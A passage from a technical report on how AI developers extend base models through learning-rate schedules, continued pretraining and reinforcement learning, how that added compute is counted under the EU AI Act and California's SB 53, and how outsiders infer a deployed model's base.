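The DeepSeek figures depend on where the count begins. The 20 releases include six updates from the V2 generation, none of which appears to have been trained from scratch. Starting the count with V3 guarantees at least one new base, and leaving V3 out lowers the share since then from 3 in 14 to 2 in 13. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 51 percent, which gives a final answer between 34 and 92 percent. DeepSeek may also be a poor guide to OpenAI, which has more chips and a larger range of products.

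GPT-4.5 shows how this simple version can fail. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives its declared cutoff as October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's, while its price was 15 to 30 times higher, according to Fortune. With the DeepSeek prior, an unchanged cutoff and a changed price give only a 15 percent chance of a new base, yet GPT-4.5 did have one. The estimate is wrong partly because it treats every price change alike. DeepSeek cut its price with V3.2-Exp because the model used attention that takes less compute, whereas a fifteenfold increase suggests a much larger network. If such an increase is ten times as likely with a new base as with a reused one, the estimate rises to 41 percent. The size of the price change is therefore worth including, but the unchanged cutoff would still have counted as evidence against a new base.

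## How the learning-rate schedule decides whether a base model can be trained further

DeepSeek made V3.1 by resuming pretraining on a base model it had first released eight months earlier. How well this works depends a lot on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower the rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model at that point but makes further training harder. With newer schedules, they can avoid most of this difficulty by resuming from a copy of the model saved before they lowered the rate.

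### Why developers lower the rate

Each update depends on how the loss, the model's error on a batch of text, changes with each weight. In its simplest form, the update is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The methods that developers actually use rescale the slope for each weight, but the learning rate still sets the overall size of the step.

A high learning rate makes fast progress early. But each batch is only a small sample of the text, so the slopes computed from it are noisy, and large steps keep carrying the weights past their best values. The model behaves a bit like a ball that rolls down a long valley while bouncing between the sides. A lower rate reduces the bouncing, so the weights can settle closer to their best values.

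Measurements fit this picture. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, tracked the weights of a 2.4-billion-parameter model and found that the loss fell much faster once the learning rate came down, although the weights were changing less. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that the loss fell smoothly along the straight line between the weights from before and after the learning rate was lowered, so both points seem to lie in the same valley. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) adds that the theory of convex (bowl-shaped) problems predicts the same sudden drop in loss, even though a language model's loss is not convex.

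### The cosine schedule commits to a length

The cosine schedule was the standard choice for years. After a short warmup, in which the rate rises from zero, it lowers the rate along half a cosine wave:

rate = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 + cos(π × t ÷ N)) ÷ 2

Here t is the number of steps since the warmup and N is the number of steps until the rate reaches its minimum. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) used a maximum of 3e-4 and a minimum of 3e-5. With those values, the rate in a 300-billion-token run is 1.65e-4 at the halfway point and 3.7e-5 at 90 percent. If the developer had planned for 600 billion tokens and stopped at 300 billion, the rate would still be 1.65e-4, and the model would not have settled. So the developer has to choose N correctly before training starts.

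Hu and colleagues tested this with a 36-million-parameter model, stopping at 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter. Each time, the cosine schedule whose length matched the run gave the lowest loss. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (*Anytime Pretraining*, 2026) found the same with a 150-million-parameter model. At the intermediate points, a cosine run tuned for a long duration did much worse than shorter tuned runs.

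A developer who wants to train beyond N can leave the learning rate at its minimum or raise it again, which researchers call re-warming. Ibrahim and colleagues tried both on a 405-million-parameter model already trained on 300 billion tokens. The model learned significantly less from new text at the minimum rate than when they re-warmed the rate and then lowered it again.

Re-warming the learning rate makes the model worse at first. When Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the original maximum rate and continued on the same dataset, the loss rose by up to 0.1. With twice the maximum, it rose by 0.2. The models were slow to recover. New text can't explain the rise, because the dataset hadn't changed. The researchers had also cleared the optimizer's memory of earlier steps, which can itself raise the loss. However, there was no such rise in the run that stayed at the minimum rate, so the higher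 rate was probably the main cause.

### Re-warming with replay of old text

When the new text differs from the old, the model also forgets some of what it knew. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training text into the new data. Ibrahim and colleagues compared replay with retraining from scratch on the old and new text combined. The old text was 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection from 2020. The new text was either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages.

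| Model and new text | Training | Loss on old text | Loss on new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million, English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5 percent replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Retrained from scratch | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 10 billion, English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5 percent replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
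| | Retrained from scratch | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| 405 million, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25 percent replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Retrained from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Without replay, training on the German text raised the loss on the old English text from 2.17 to 3.56. With replay, the continued models came within 0.02 of the retrained ones' loss on average. The replayed text replaced some of the new text, so it added no compute. Continuing took half as many new training tokens as retraining in the English cases and 40 percent as many in the German case.

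Benchmark averages were also close, at 47.7 percent for the continued 10-billion-parameter model and 48.0 for the retrained one. On MMLU, however, the continued model scored 28.8 percent, not far above guessing, while the retrained one scored 37.8. Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran each experiment only once, suspected that their models had been trained on too little data, and noted that another team later used the same methods without losing accuracy on MMLU.

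A developer can therefore continue training an old base model that used a cosine schedule, but some of the added training goes into recovering from the re-warming, and the developer needs the old data, or something like it, for replay. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a fully decayed model is not necessarily the best one to continue from. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) uses the compute already spent on a checkpoint to predict the best learning rate and batch size for continuing it. Developers had mostly chosen these settings by trial and error.

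### The warmup-stable-decay schedule

Hu and colleagues proposed splitting the run into separate phases, and their name for the result, warmup-stable-decay or WSD, has stuck. If s is the current step, W the end of the warmup, D the start of the decay and η the maximum rate, the schedule is:

- during warmup, while s is below W: rate = η × s ÷ W
- in the constant phase, from W to D: rate = η
- in the decay, from D onwards: rate = η × f(s − D)

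The function f falls from 1 to zero or near zero. For MiniCPM, a pair of small models, Hu and colleagues set η to 0.01 and halved the learning rate every 5,000 steps during the decay.

The first two formulas don't include the total length of the run, so the developer can put off choosing D until a finished model is needed. After the decay, the developer can return to the checkpoint saved at D, where the learning rate is still high, and continue training at that rate.

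Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30,000 H100s. In BF16 at 40 percent utilization, the cluster processes about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. In this example, each learning-rate decay covers the last 10 percent of the finished model's training tokens.

| Days | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–26 | Constant rate, up to 45 trillion tokens | Saved checkpoint |
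| 27–29 | Decay over 5 trillion tokens | Base model with 3e25 FLOP |
| 30–56 | Back to the 45-trillion checkpoint, constant rate up to 90 trillion | Saved checkpoint |
| 57–61 | Decay over 10 trillion tokens | Base model with 6e25 FLOP |
| 62–88 | Back to the 90-trillion checkpoint, constant rate up to 135 trillion | Saved checkpoint |
| 89–97 | Decay over 15 trillion tokens | Base model with 9e25 FLOP |

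The cluster performs 9.9e25 FLOP in total and produces three base models, which would take 1.8e26 FLOP to train separately. The two earlier decays used 9e24 FLOP of the cluster's total and contribute nothing to the largest model. Meterez and colleagues describe WSD as only "nearly-anytime" because the developer has to store checkpoints and run a new decay for each release.

The 3e25 and 6e25 models both branch from the checkpoint at 45 trillion tokens, so the 6e25 model shares most of the smaller model's training but does not continue from the finished version, which had a few more days of its own training. A developer could release a product built on the 3e25 model while the larger models were still training, and the products might look like one family.

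Branches can also differ in their data. Many developers save their best text for the decay, when the loss falls fastest. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of this by decaying one checkpoint of the 2.4-billion-parameter model twice, once on ordinary pretraining text and once with high-quality text and example answers mixed in. After the same fine-tuning, the second version scored 50.9 percent on MMLU, against 44.6 for the first, and 42.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 27.7. In a similar test with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, MMLU rose by less than two points and GSM8K fell slightly. The gains therefore vary, but two models from one checkpoint can score quite differently with almost the same compute.

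### How well a short decay works

In Hu and colleagues' tests on models with 36 million parameters, WSD matched cosine when the decay covered 10 percent of the tokens, but fell short at 2.5 percent. They also kept training a model of this size until it matched one with 170 million parameters. This took about four times the training compute, but the smaller model needed about a fifth of the compute to run.

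Hägele and colleagues repeated the comparison more thoroughly. With 210 million parameters and a decay over the last 20 percent of training, WSD almost exactly matched the best cosine runs at several lengths. On a run of about 20 billion tokens, even a 5 percent decay nearly matched cosine if the rate fell steeply at first and then more gently. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Its average benchmark score was 46.3 percent with cosine and 46.2 percent with either of two forms of decay, and the results also matched on a longer run of 460 billion tokens. They found the same with 8 billion parameters, but that test used only 12 billion tokens, far too few to show much about a real run.

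Industrial work has since supported the method for continued pretraining. In *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026), WSD matched or beat cosine on a 2.6-billion-parameter model at every learning rate tried, up to the one chosen for the final runs. A 20,000-step decay then improved all three reported search and recommendation scores. An earlier checkpoint was better to decay than the last one, because the search scores had begun to worsen late in the constant phase, when good search data was running short. Being able to extend a run at will is therefore less useful if the developer has little new text. *Thomson* (2026) also describes a constant phase that the team could lengthen as needed, followed by a decay over the last 20 percent of the tokens. The continued pretraining weakened the model's handling of long texts, which the team had to restore afterwards.

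### The Power scheduler

A constant phase can run forever in principle, but the best constant rate depends on how long the run lasts. *Power Scheduler* (Shen, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) searched for the best rate with WSD on models of 12 to 121 million parameters. At one batch size, the best rate was 0.0128 for a run of 2 billion tokens and 0.0008 for 256 billion. A developer who picks a rate for a short run and keeps extending it will eventually train at too high a rate.

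Their solution lets the rate fall slowly with the number of tokens already processed:

rate = the smaller of 0.02 and 4 × batch size × n^(−0.51)

Here n is the number of tokens so far, and batch size is the number of text sequences in each step. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the learning rate is about 0.010 after 100 billion tokens, 0.0031 after a trillion and 0.00096 after 10 trillion. Each doubling of the tokens lowers it by about 30 percent. The formula does not include the planned length of training, so the developer can stop at any point and add a short final decay, as with WSD.

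Shen and colleagues compared the three schedules on models with about 1 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Lower is better for both perplexity and log-perplexity.

| Model | Measure | Cosine | WSD | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Perplexity | 14.5 | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Dense | Average benchmark score | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Perplexity | 15.7 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
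| Mixture-of-experts | Average benchmark score | 55.1 | 55.7 | 55.9 |

The Power scheduler's advantage over WSD is small, and the comparison was somewhat unfair. Shen and colleagues ran cosine and WSD at a maximum rate of 0.01, the value from MiniCPM, but their own formula for the best WSD rate gives about 0.0036 for this batch size and length. With a rate tuned to a trillion tokens, WSD might have done just as well. But a developer can tune the rate this way only if the length is known in advance, which the Power scheduler doesn't require. The Power scheduler helps less with a modest extension than with an open-ended one, because tripling a run lowers the ideal rate by a little over 40 percent, and a somewhat high rate may be tolerable for that long.

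*Puro-2B* (2026) used a similar open-ended phase for a small model, but its findings about the decay differ from those of the earlier papers. In its experiments, longer runs worked better with longer decays, whereas Hägele and colleagues had found that longer runs need a smaller share of training for the decay. The final Puro-2B run spent 439 billion tokens in the open-ended phase and 960 billion in the decay, so the team had to commit to an endpoint with more than two-thirds of the training still to come. If large models also benefit from such long decays, a developer who wants the best result has much less freedom to extend a run late than the 10 percent rule suggests.

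### Averaging checkpoints instead of decaying

Hägele and colleagues found in 2024 that averaging several recent checkpoints greatly improved a model trained at a constant learning rate, but did not lower its loss as far as a proper decay. If a high rate makes the weights bounce around a good value, averaging should cancel much of the bouncing, and it takes almost no compute.

Meterez and colleagues improved on Hägele and colleagues' results by averaging the model's parameters over a period that grew with the length of the run, instead of a fixed one. They trained models with 150 million parameters on up to 32 times the usual compute-optimal amount of data, and models with 300 million on up to 16 times. At most points along a single run, the averaged model had about the same loss as a cosine run tuned for exactly that length. When they chose the settings partway through the run, only the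 earliest point showed a clear gap. *WSM* (2025) gives a reason to expect this by showing that a suitably weighted average approximates a given learning-rate decay.

These are small models, but Nvidia used averaging on a much larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a WSD run in which the team averaged recent checkpoints to estimate how good the model would be after a decay, instead of running separate test decays. The run still ended with a full decay, during which the advantage of averaging narrowed, but the team chose an average of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as the final base model. Those averaged weights never existed at any point during training, so even a developer with complete records could not identify the step that produced them.

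### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

All these experiments measure the base model mainly by its own loss or scores. Users get a model that has also been through post-training, and a better base model doesn't always lead to a better product.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an older 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 3 percent lower on a test of its answers, and 2 percent lower on science questions, than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint. It performed roughly the same as a checkpoint trained on half as much text.

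"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" argues that longer training makes the weights more sensitive to any change. The researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduced the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

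A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This might mean that larger models avoid the decline, or only that this one had not trained long enough to show it. It was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Nesov estimates that GPT-4o was trained on about 1,700 tokens per active parameter, which is between the two, so it is unclear from this experiment whether a model like GPT-4o would show the decline.

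Much of the problem may come from the decay rather than the amount of text, as Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They measured how much a small random change to the weights altered the predictions of two models trained with WSD, Apertus 8B and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. This sensitivity stayed flat through the constant phase and rose sharply as soon as the rate began to fall. SmolLM3 checkpoints from exactly that point on also forgot much more when fine-tuned. In the valley picture, the decay takes the model down into a narrow part, where a step of the same size does more harm.

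Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Springer and colleagues' small models also complicate the explanation, because all of them were trained until the learning rate reached zero, and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But a longer cosine run spends more steps at low rates, so that test doesn't fully separate the effects of learning-rate decay and training length either.

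Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the practical consequence by leaving out the decay. After pretraining, their constant-rate models had a higher loss than the best decayed ones, by 0.07 at 1 billion parameters and 0.13 at 8 billion. After fine-tuning, however, the constant-rate models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The researchers searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model, so a badly chosen rate doesn't explain the decayed models' lower scores. The 0.3-point difference could easily be noise, but when the researchers added a mid-training stage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained at a constant rate throughout again scored 1.1 points higher.

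If this holds for large models, a checkpoint from the constant phase is the better starting point for both post-training and more pretraining, and a developer that kept one would have little reason to return to the decayed version. But these studies used models of at most 8 billion parameters and looked mainly at supervised fine-tuning. None tested the long reinforcement learning used to train models like o1. DeepSeek's V3.1 suggests that a large developer can train a base model further and still post-train it successfully.

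### Which developers use these schedules

The clearest large example is DeepSeek's further training of DeepSeek-V2, described by Ibrahim and colleagues. The company took a checkpoint from before the learning rate decayed, trained it on another 6 trillion tokens with 30 percent replay, and then lowered the rate. The new model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. One commenter in the LessWrong thread imagined OpenAI doing something very similar with GPT-4o's base model.

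Nemotron 3 Super is the largest open model in this report whose developer explicitly reports using a WSD schedule. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 are smaller examples. Meta, by contrast, used a cosine schedule for Llama 3, according to Shen and colleagues. All these models were trained with well under 1e26 FLOP, so they don't establish that a constant high learning rate stays stable in the largest runs.

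They are even weaker evidence about closed companies. OpenAI has not published the schedule for GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues' paper came out in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o and probably after its pretraining had ended, so OpenAI is unlikely to have got the idea from that paper. OpenAI could have known about it anyway, since Hägele and colleagues trace a schedule of the same shape to 2022 work on image models. If OpenAI kept a checkpoint from a constant phase, it could have extended GPT-4o's base during the summer of 2024 with little waste. If it used a cosine schedule, it could still have re-warmed the model and replayed old text, but the model would have got worse temporarily and might have ended up slightly worse.

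## How much compute is added after the first release

If OpenAI kept training GPT-4o's base model in the summer of 2024, o1 started from a base with more compute behind it than any estimate for GPT-4o itself would show. For this reason it helps to treat a model's training compute as a running total:

C = pretraining + continued pretraining + reinforcement learning

A model's total includes only the training that led to that model. R1's reinforcement learning, for example, doesn't count towards DeepSeek-V3.1, because DeepSeek built V3.1 on V3's base model. Whether later training matters depends on how much compute it adds. Epoch AI's benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an extra 6 percent would be negligible compared with the error, while a doubling would be about as large as the error.

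### Two extended base models

DeepSeek-V3.1 is a small extension. On its model card, DeepSeek explains that it took V3's original base checkpoint and trained it on 630 billion tokens at a context of 32,000, then on 209 billion at 128,000. V3 had gone through the same two phases with far less text. The original pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, and the network uses 37 billion parameters per token:

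original: 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.3e24 FLOP

added: 6 × 37e9 × 0.839e12 = 1.9e23 FLOP

The added compute is a little under 6 percent. This is probably too low, because the rule leaves out attention and both phases used long contexts. V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. In a network of that shape, attention takes slightly more compute than everything else at the shorter context length, and more than four times as much as everything else at the longer one. Including attention in both the added and the original compute raises the share to about 15 percent. That figure is closer to an upper limit, since training software can skip attention between unrelated documents in the same sequence.

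V3.1 improved much more on some tests than one might expect from these shares. Without its reasoning mode, it scored 66.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, compared with 45.4 percent for V3-0324. But its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell slightly, and DeepSeek attributes the better tool use to post-training, so the extra pretraining was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

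Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, added far more. Its Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot took a checkpoint from near the end of that run and trained it on another 15 trillion tokens of text, images and video. Two shorter stages of 500 billion and 200 billion tokens then lengthened the context:

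original: 6 × 32e9 × 15e12 = 2.9e24 FLOP

added: 6 × 32e9 × 15.7e12 = 3.0e24 FLOP

Moonshot therefore slightly more than doubled the base model's training compute. The sum excludes the separate training of the image-processing part, which took very little compute.

Moonshot's own experiments help explain why it trained for so long. With total tokens held fixed, mixing in 10 percent images from the start gave better results than adding 50 percent images near the end, even on most of the text tests. A quick add-on would have taken less compute but probably given worse results. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also uses continued pretraining for a similar purpose, extending open models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to handle images and audio.

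### Repeating text when new text runs out

Another fifteen trillion tokens of good text are hard to find, so a developer that has already used most of the good text has to repeat more of it. Moonshot added images, video and new text, increased the share of code, and limited how often each source could repeat.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how much of the text was new. Up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that the returns fell, and eventually more passes added almost nothing. Their formula converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of new ones:

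equivalent tokens = U + U × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R ÷ 15.4))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and 15.4 is a constant fitted to the experiments. Nesov's scenario for GPT-4o has 30 trillion unique tokens and five passes, so R is 4:

30 + 30 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−4 ÷ 15.4)) = 136 trillion

The 150 trillion training tokens would therefore be worth about 136 trillion new ones, which supports his view that five passes do little harm. The table extends the calculation.

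| Passes over 30 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Equivalent new tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 trillion | 30 trillion | 100 percent |
| 4 | 120 trillion | 112 trillion | 85 percent |
| 5 | 150 trillion | 136 trillion | 80 percent |
| 10 | 300 trillion | 234 trillion | 58 percent |
| 20 | 600 trillion | 357 trillion | 30 percent |
| 40 | 1,200 trillion | 455 trillion | 8 percent |

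Later work suggests that the constant depends on the training recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that with the usual settings, too many passes eventually make a model worse, which the formula doesn't allow for. Using about 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, prevented this. The main experiments used only 200 million tokens, so it's uncertain how much this would help a frontier developer.

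The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much OpenAI could have gained by extending GPT-4o's base. Two months on 30,000 H100s, in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, would have added 6.2e25 FLOP, or about 104 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Even if OpenAI had already made five passes over its text, those tokens would have been worth about 72 trillion new ones. A large extension was therefore possible in principle, but OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 over the same months and may not have had that many chips to spare.

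### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't run out of text in the same way, because the model writes its own. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes the usual six. If the model learns from each token once, the sum is:

reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 3.8e25 FLOP of pretraining, adding 10 percent more compute would take almost 5 trillion generated tokens, or 475 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The developer would need a large stock of problems and some way of judging the answers.

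The share varies widely among the models whose developers have disclosed it. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2 percent as many chip-hours as its pretraining. For Olmo 3.1 Think, the extra 21 days of reinforcement learning alone took about 12 percent as much chip time as pretraining. The share of FLOP was probably lower, because chips usually run well below their peak speed while generating text.

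OpenAI has not published how much compute it adds to a model after the first release. In its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the o-series reasoning models took 1 to 30 percent of their base models' compute. Using Epoch's range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, that would be 1e23 to 1.5e25 FLOP. For other products, mainly updates of GPT-4o such as image generation, Epoch assumed 1 to 100 percent. These ranges are inputs to a cost estimate and reflect outsiders' uncertainty about how much compute OpenAI used.

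Epoch AI assumed that GPT-5's reinforcement learning used 10 to 200 percent as much compute as its pretraining, and its median estimate for the total was about 5e25 FLOP. The upper part of that range is plausible for a model released in August 2025. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning would have grown from 1 percent of pretraining compute in September 2024 to 100 percent by May 2025.

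It is hard to infer the size of the pretraining run from the estimated total. If reinforcement learning added 10 percent to the pretraining compute, a total of 5e25 FLOP includes 4.5e25 of pretraining, but if it added 200 percent, pretraining accounts for only 1.7e25. This uncertainty makes it harder to work out which base model OpenAI used.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5

To explain why GPT-5 used less total training compute, Epoch AI starts with the new reasoning methods, which allowed a roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute. At the time, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less.

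OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got a better model still, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning on a larger model is slower and needs more testing, and good training problems take time to design. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller model because its answers are cheaper to produce, but Epoch AI is less sure of this, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

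The argument is fairly convincing, but the numbers leave some doubt. If pretraining took 5e25 FLOP and reinforcement learning added 200 percent, GPT-5 would have used 1.5e26 FLOP, more than the 1.2e26 at the low end of the hardware-based range for GPT-4.5. Both inputs would have to be near the top of their ranges for this to happen. The comparison also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

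### When later training exceeds the base

The largest disclosed additions come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. After users found references to Kimi in its Composer 2 model, Cursor confirmed it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

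Cursor put its own share of Composer 2.5's compute at 85 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the other 15 percent equally between K2 and K2.5. The token counts above also give two nearly equal parts. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says both Composer models start from the same K2.5 checkpoint, so each total below adds Cursor's training compute to that of K2.5.

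| Model | Starting point | Compute added | Running total | Added as a share of the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9e23 FLOP | 3.5e24 FLOP | 6 percent |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 3.0e24 FLOP | 5.9e24 FLOP | 105 percent |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 1.8e25 FLOP | 2.4e25 FLOP | 300 percent |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 3.3e25 FLOP | 3.9e25 FLOP | 570 percent |

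The first two rows are calculated from token counts without the correction for attention, and leave out post-training. The Composer rows are less certain, because Cursor didn't explain what it meant by compute. If it was comparing chip time, the added FLOP would be lower.

Cursor also didn't publish how its share divides between continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, but an experiment in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests that each makes the other more useful. Cursor gave versions of a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions with lower error at predicting code before reinforcement learning reached higher rewards.

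A fourfold increase in compute raised scores much more on one coding benchmark than on another. On CursorBench, Cursor's own coding test, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, it rose from 65.1 to 73.7 when Cursor ran both models, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. Someone who estimated Composer 2's compute from general benchmarks could easily miss most of the compute Cursor added.

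### Whether to count the teacher

The running total does not specify how to count text that another model wrote. Moonshot, for example, generated K2.5's example answers with K2, K2 Thinking and several in-house expert models. The total could reasonably ignore such text, include the compute used to generate it, or also include the compute used to train the models that generated it.

Suppose a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text for a student model whose own training takes 4e25 FLOP. Generating the text takes 2 × 5e11 × 1e12 = 1e24 FLOP, which raises the student's total by 2.5 percent. If the teacher's training took 2.5e26 FLOP, counting that too would raise the student's total to about 2.9e26 FLOP, more than seven times the original 4e25.

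For a running total, it seems most sensible to count the compute a teacher model uses to write training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher may help train a dozen students, and adding its full training compute to each would count the same run a dozen times. In Moonshot's case, it would also count K2's pretraining twice, since K2 Thinking descends from K2. But leaving out the teacher's training understates the compute a company without a teacher would need to reach the same result, so a total that includes it is more informative for judging how hard a model is to reproduce.

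Similarly, recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, but doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher model.

### How the law counts later training

The running total of training compute matters under two laws. One of them, California's SB 53, counts later training toward its threshold of 1e26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by changing the number format.

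The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk above 1e25 FLOP applies to models that keep changing. They count the large pretraining run and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, as part of the same model. Providers should estimate total training compute before they start and keep tracking it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that they will.

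Epoch AI also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model in its database, but for the practical reason that the many post-trained variants are hard to track. Unlike a database entry, the EU approach has a legal consequence, because a model can start below the threshold and pass it months after release.

When another company does the later training, it becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is 3.3e24 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and 3.3e22 FLOP for any other. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed these thresholds in 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

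Composer 2 shows how a model can cross the EU threshold only through later training:

1. Kimi K2.5 had a total of about 5.9e24 FLOP, below 1e25.
2. A third of that is 2.0e24, and Cursor added about 1.8e25, nine times as much. By the Commission's test, Cursor is the provider of the new model.
3. The new total is about 2.4e25, well above 1e25. Cursor's own training would exceed the threshold even without the base.

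Even if Cursor added only a quarter of the compute estimated here, the total would still pass 1e25. Cursor could argue that a model specialised in coding isn't general-purpose, or contest the presumption of systemic risk, as the Act allows. An outside company that repeated DeepSeek's extension of V3 would have used at most about 15 percent of the original compute, too little to become the provider.

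Neither Composer model comes near California's threshold. A model trained entirely by one developer, with 6e25 FLOP of pretraining, would cross it if later training added more than two-thirds as much again, which is well within the range Epoch AI considered for GPT-5. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. If it meant ten times Composer 2.5's total, the larger model would use about 3.9e26 FLOP.

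## Tests that identify the base of a deployed model

Few developers leave a clue as obvious as the references to Kimi in Composer 2, so outsiders usually have to infer the base model from a system's answers, price and speed. Researchers have tried several tests that use such evidence on open models whose base is public, which shows roughly how often the tests are wrong.

### Measured knowledge cutoffs

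Developers often declare a knowledge cutoff, but the declared date can be far from the real one. Asking the model is no more reliable, and Grok 4, for example, gave a date about a year earlier than the one xAI declares. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measures the cutoff with questions about dated news events.

The researchers started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A DeepSeek model drafted some 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. A typical question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The DeepSeek model also scored the answers from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 500.

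The researchers then sorted each model's marks by event date and ran a changepoint algorithm, which looks for dates where the average shifts abruptly. In its usual form, the algorithm picks the split dates that minimise the total squared distance between each mark and the average of its stretch, plus a penalty for every split. Without the penalty, it would split the series at every small dip.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops |
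|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 |
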